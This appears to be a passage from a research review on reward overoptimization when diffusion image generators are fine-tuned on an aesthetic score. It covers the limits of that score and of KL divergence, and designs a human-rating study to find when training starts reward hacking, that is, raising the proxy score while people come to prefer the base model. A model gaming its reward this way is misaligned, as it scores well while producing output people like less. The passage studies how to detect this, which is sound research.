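The aesthetic score is an imperfect measure of how far training has gone, even though training raises it, because base models start from different scores in different studies. Stable Diffusion 1.5 averages 5.40 on animal prompts in the study by Lee's group, 5.73 in Prabhudesai's and 5.79 in Uehara's, so a score of 7 is a gain of 1.6 in the first study and 1.2 in the last. There is also no score at which other measures must fall. When Lee's group ran DAV's search on top of the trained generator, the pictures had an average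 aesthetic score of 9.18, while ImageReward was 0.91, almost exactly the base model's value.

KL divergence measures how far the generator has moved from the base model, not whether the change was good. A generator that produces only the highest-scoring 0.1% of the base model's wolves has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, but so does one that produces a random 0.1% of them, with no gain in score. Researchers also usually compute KL divergence over all the denoising steps, so two methods that produce the same images could have different measured values.

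A useful report of speed would give the number of reward queries, the score and the KL divergence at the same checkpoints. The number of reward queries shows how soon a researcher using a given method has to stop. Score and KL divergence are better for comparing methods, since they show how much each method gained and how much it changed the generator.

### What a direct test would need

Researchers could measure when the score stops tracking human judgment by saving checkpoints at fixed intervals during training on the aesthetic score and having people compare each one with the base model. Let L be the share of comparisons in which people prefer the checkpoint. Overoptimization starts when L peaks while the aesthetic score is still rising. Once L falls below 50%, people prefer the base model, which corresponds to He and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

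Lee and colleagues' results for DDPO give a rough idea of how many comparisons this would take. ImageReward's formula converts the gap between two scores into a predicted preference. The last column below shows how many independent comparisons are needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing that preference from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level.

| DDPO checkpoint | ImageReward (base model: 0.90) | Predicted share preferring the base model | Comparisons needed |
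|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | 0.96 | 48.5% | about 8,700 |
| 200 epochs | 0.85 | 51% | about 12,500 |
| 300 epochs | 0.67 | 56% | about 600 |
| 400 epochs | 0.28 | 65% | about 90 |
| 500 epochs | −0.44 | 79% | about 20 |

If ImageReward is roughly right, a study of ordinary size could easily show that people prefer the base model to a late checkpoint, but it would be hard to find the checkpoint where preference peaks. The real preferences could be stronger than ImageReward predicts, especially early in training, since people may like the change of style more than its scores suggest. Judgments by the same person or about the same picture aren't independent, so the study would need more judgments than if they were.

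More raters wouldn't reduce the variation between training runs. At 400 epochs, ImageReward had a standard deviation of about 1 across the three DDPO runs. The average of three runs then has a standard error of about 0.6, nearly as large as the drop the study would measure. Twenty-five runs would reduce the standard error to 0.2. That many runs would be practical with DRaFT, which took 1.7 GPU-hours per run in that study, or about 43 GPU-hours for 25 runs.

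The raters should answer separate questions about liking, fidelity and variety:

- **Liking:** raters see one picture from the base model and one from the checkpoint, without the prompt, and choose the one they like more.
- **Fidelity:** raters see one picture with its prompt and answer yes or no for each detail, such as "Are there four wolves?"
- **Variety:** raters see nine pictures from different seeds for the same prompt, next to nine from the base model, and choose the more varied set.

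Asking annotators to judge several qualities in one question would make it unclear which quality caused a change in their answers. In a separate test of style control, Shen and colleagues asked annotators which of two images better matched the requested style, and used overall aesthetics to break ties. That is sensible for choosing the better model, but a win could mean either a closer match to the style or a prettier picture. In a test of the aesthetic score, someone might love every picture and also notice that all nine are the same, and a single combined answer would not show both judgments.

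Animal names alone would make the fidelity question too easy, so the prompts should also include colours, numbers and plain backgrounds, and some should specify a photograph. Researchers would need to fix the seeds, prompts and guidance weight in advance and keep every picture, including the bad ones.

It would also help to show raters pictures that the base model made and the predictor selected. If wolf scores have a standard deviation of 0.21, the best of 16 wolves will average about 0.37 above the mean, or 6.3. Raters could compare these with pictures from a fine-tuned checkpoint that also averages 6.3. If they liked the selected pictures and disliked the fine-tuned ones, the problem would be how training reached the score. If they disliked both, the predictor would already be wrong about ordinary pictures with high scores. The comparison would need many more pictures at higher scores,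 since matching DDPO's average of 6.63 would mean picking the best of roughly 900 wolves.

Finally, researchers should run ImageReward and the other second metrics on the pictures that people rate. If people's ratings peaked at the same checkpoint as ImageReward, that would support using ImageReward to estimate when earlier runs went wrong. If people kept preferring pictures from later checkpoints after ImageReward started to fall, some published runs may have stayed useful for longer than their second metrics suggest.
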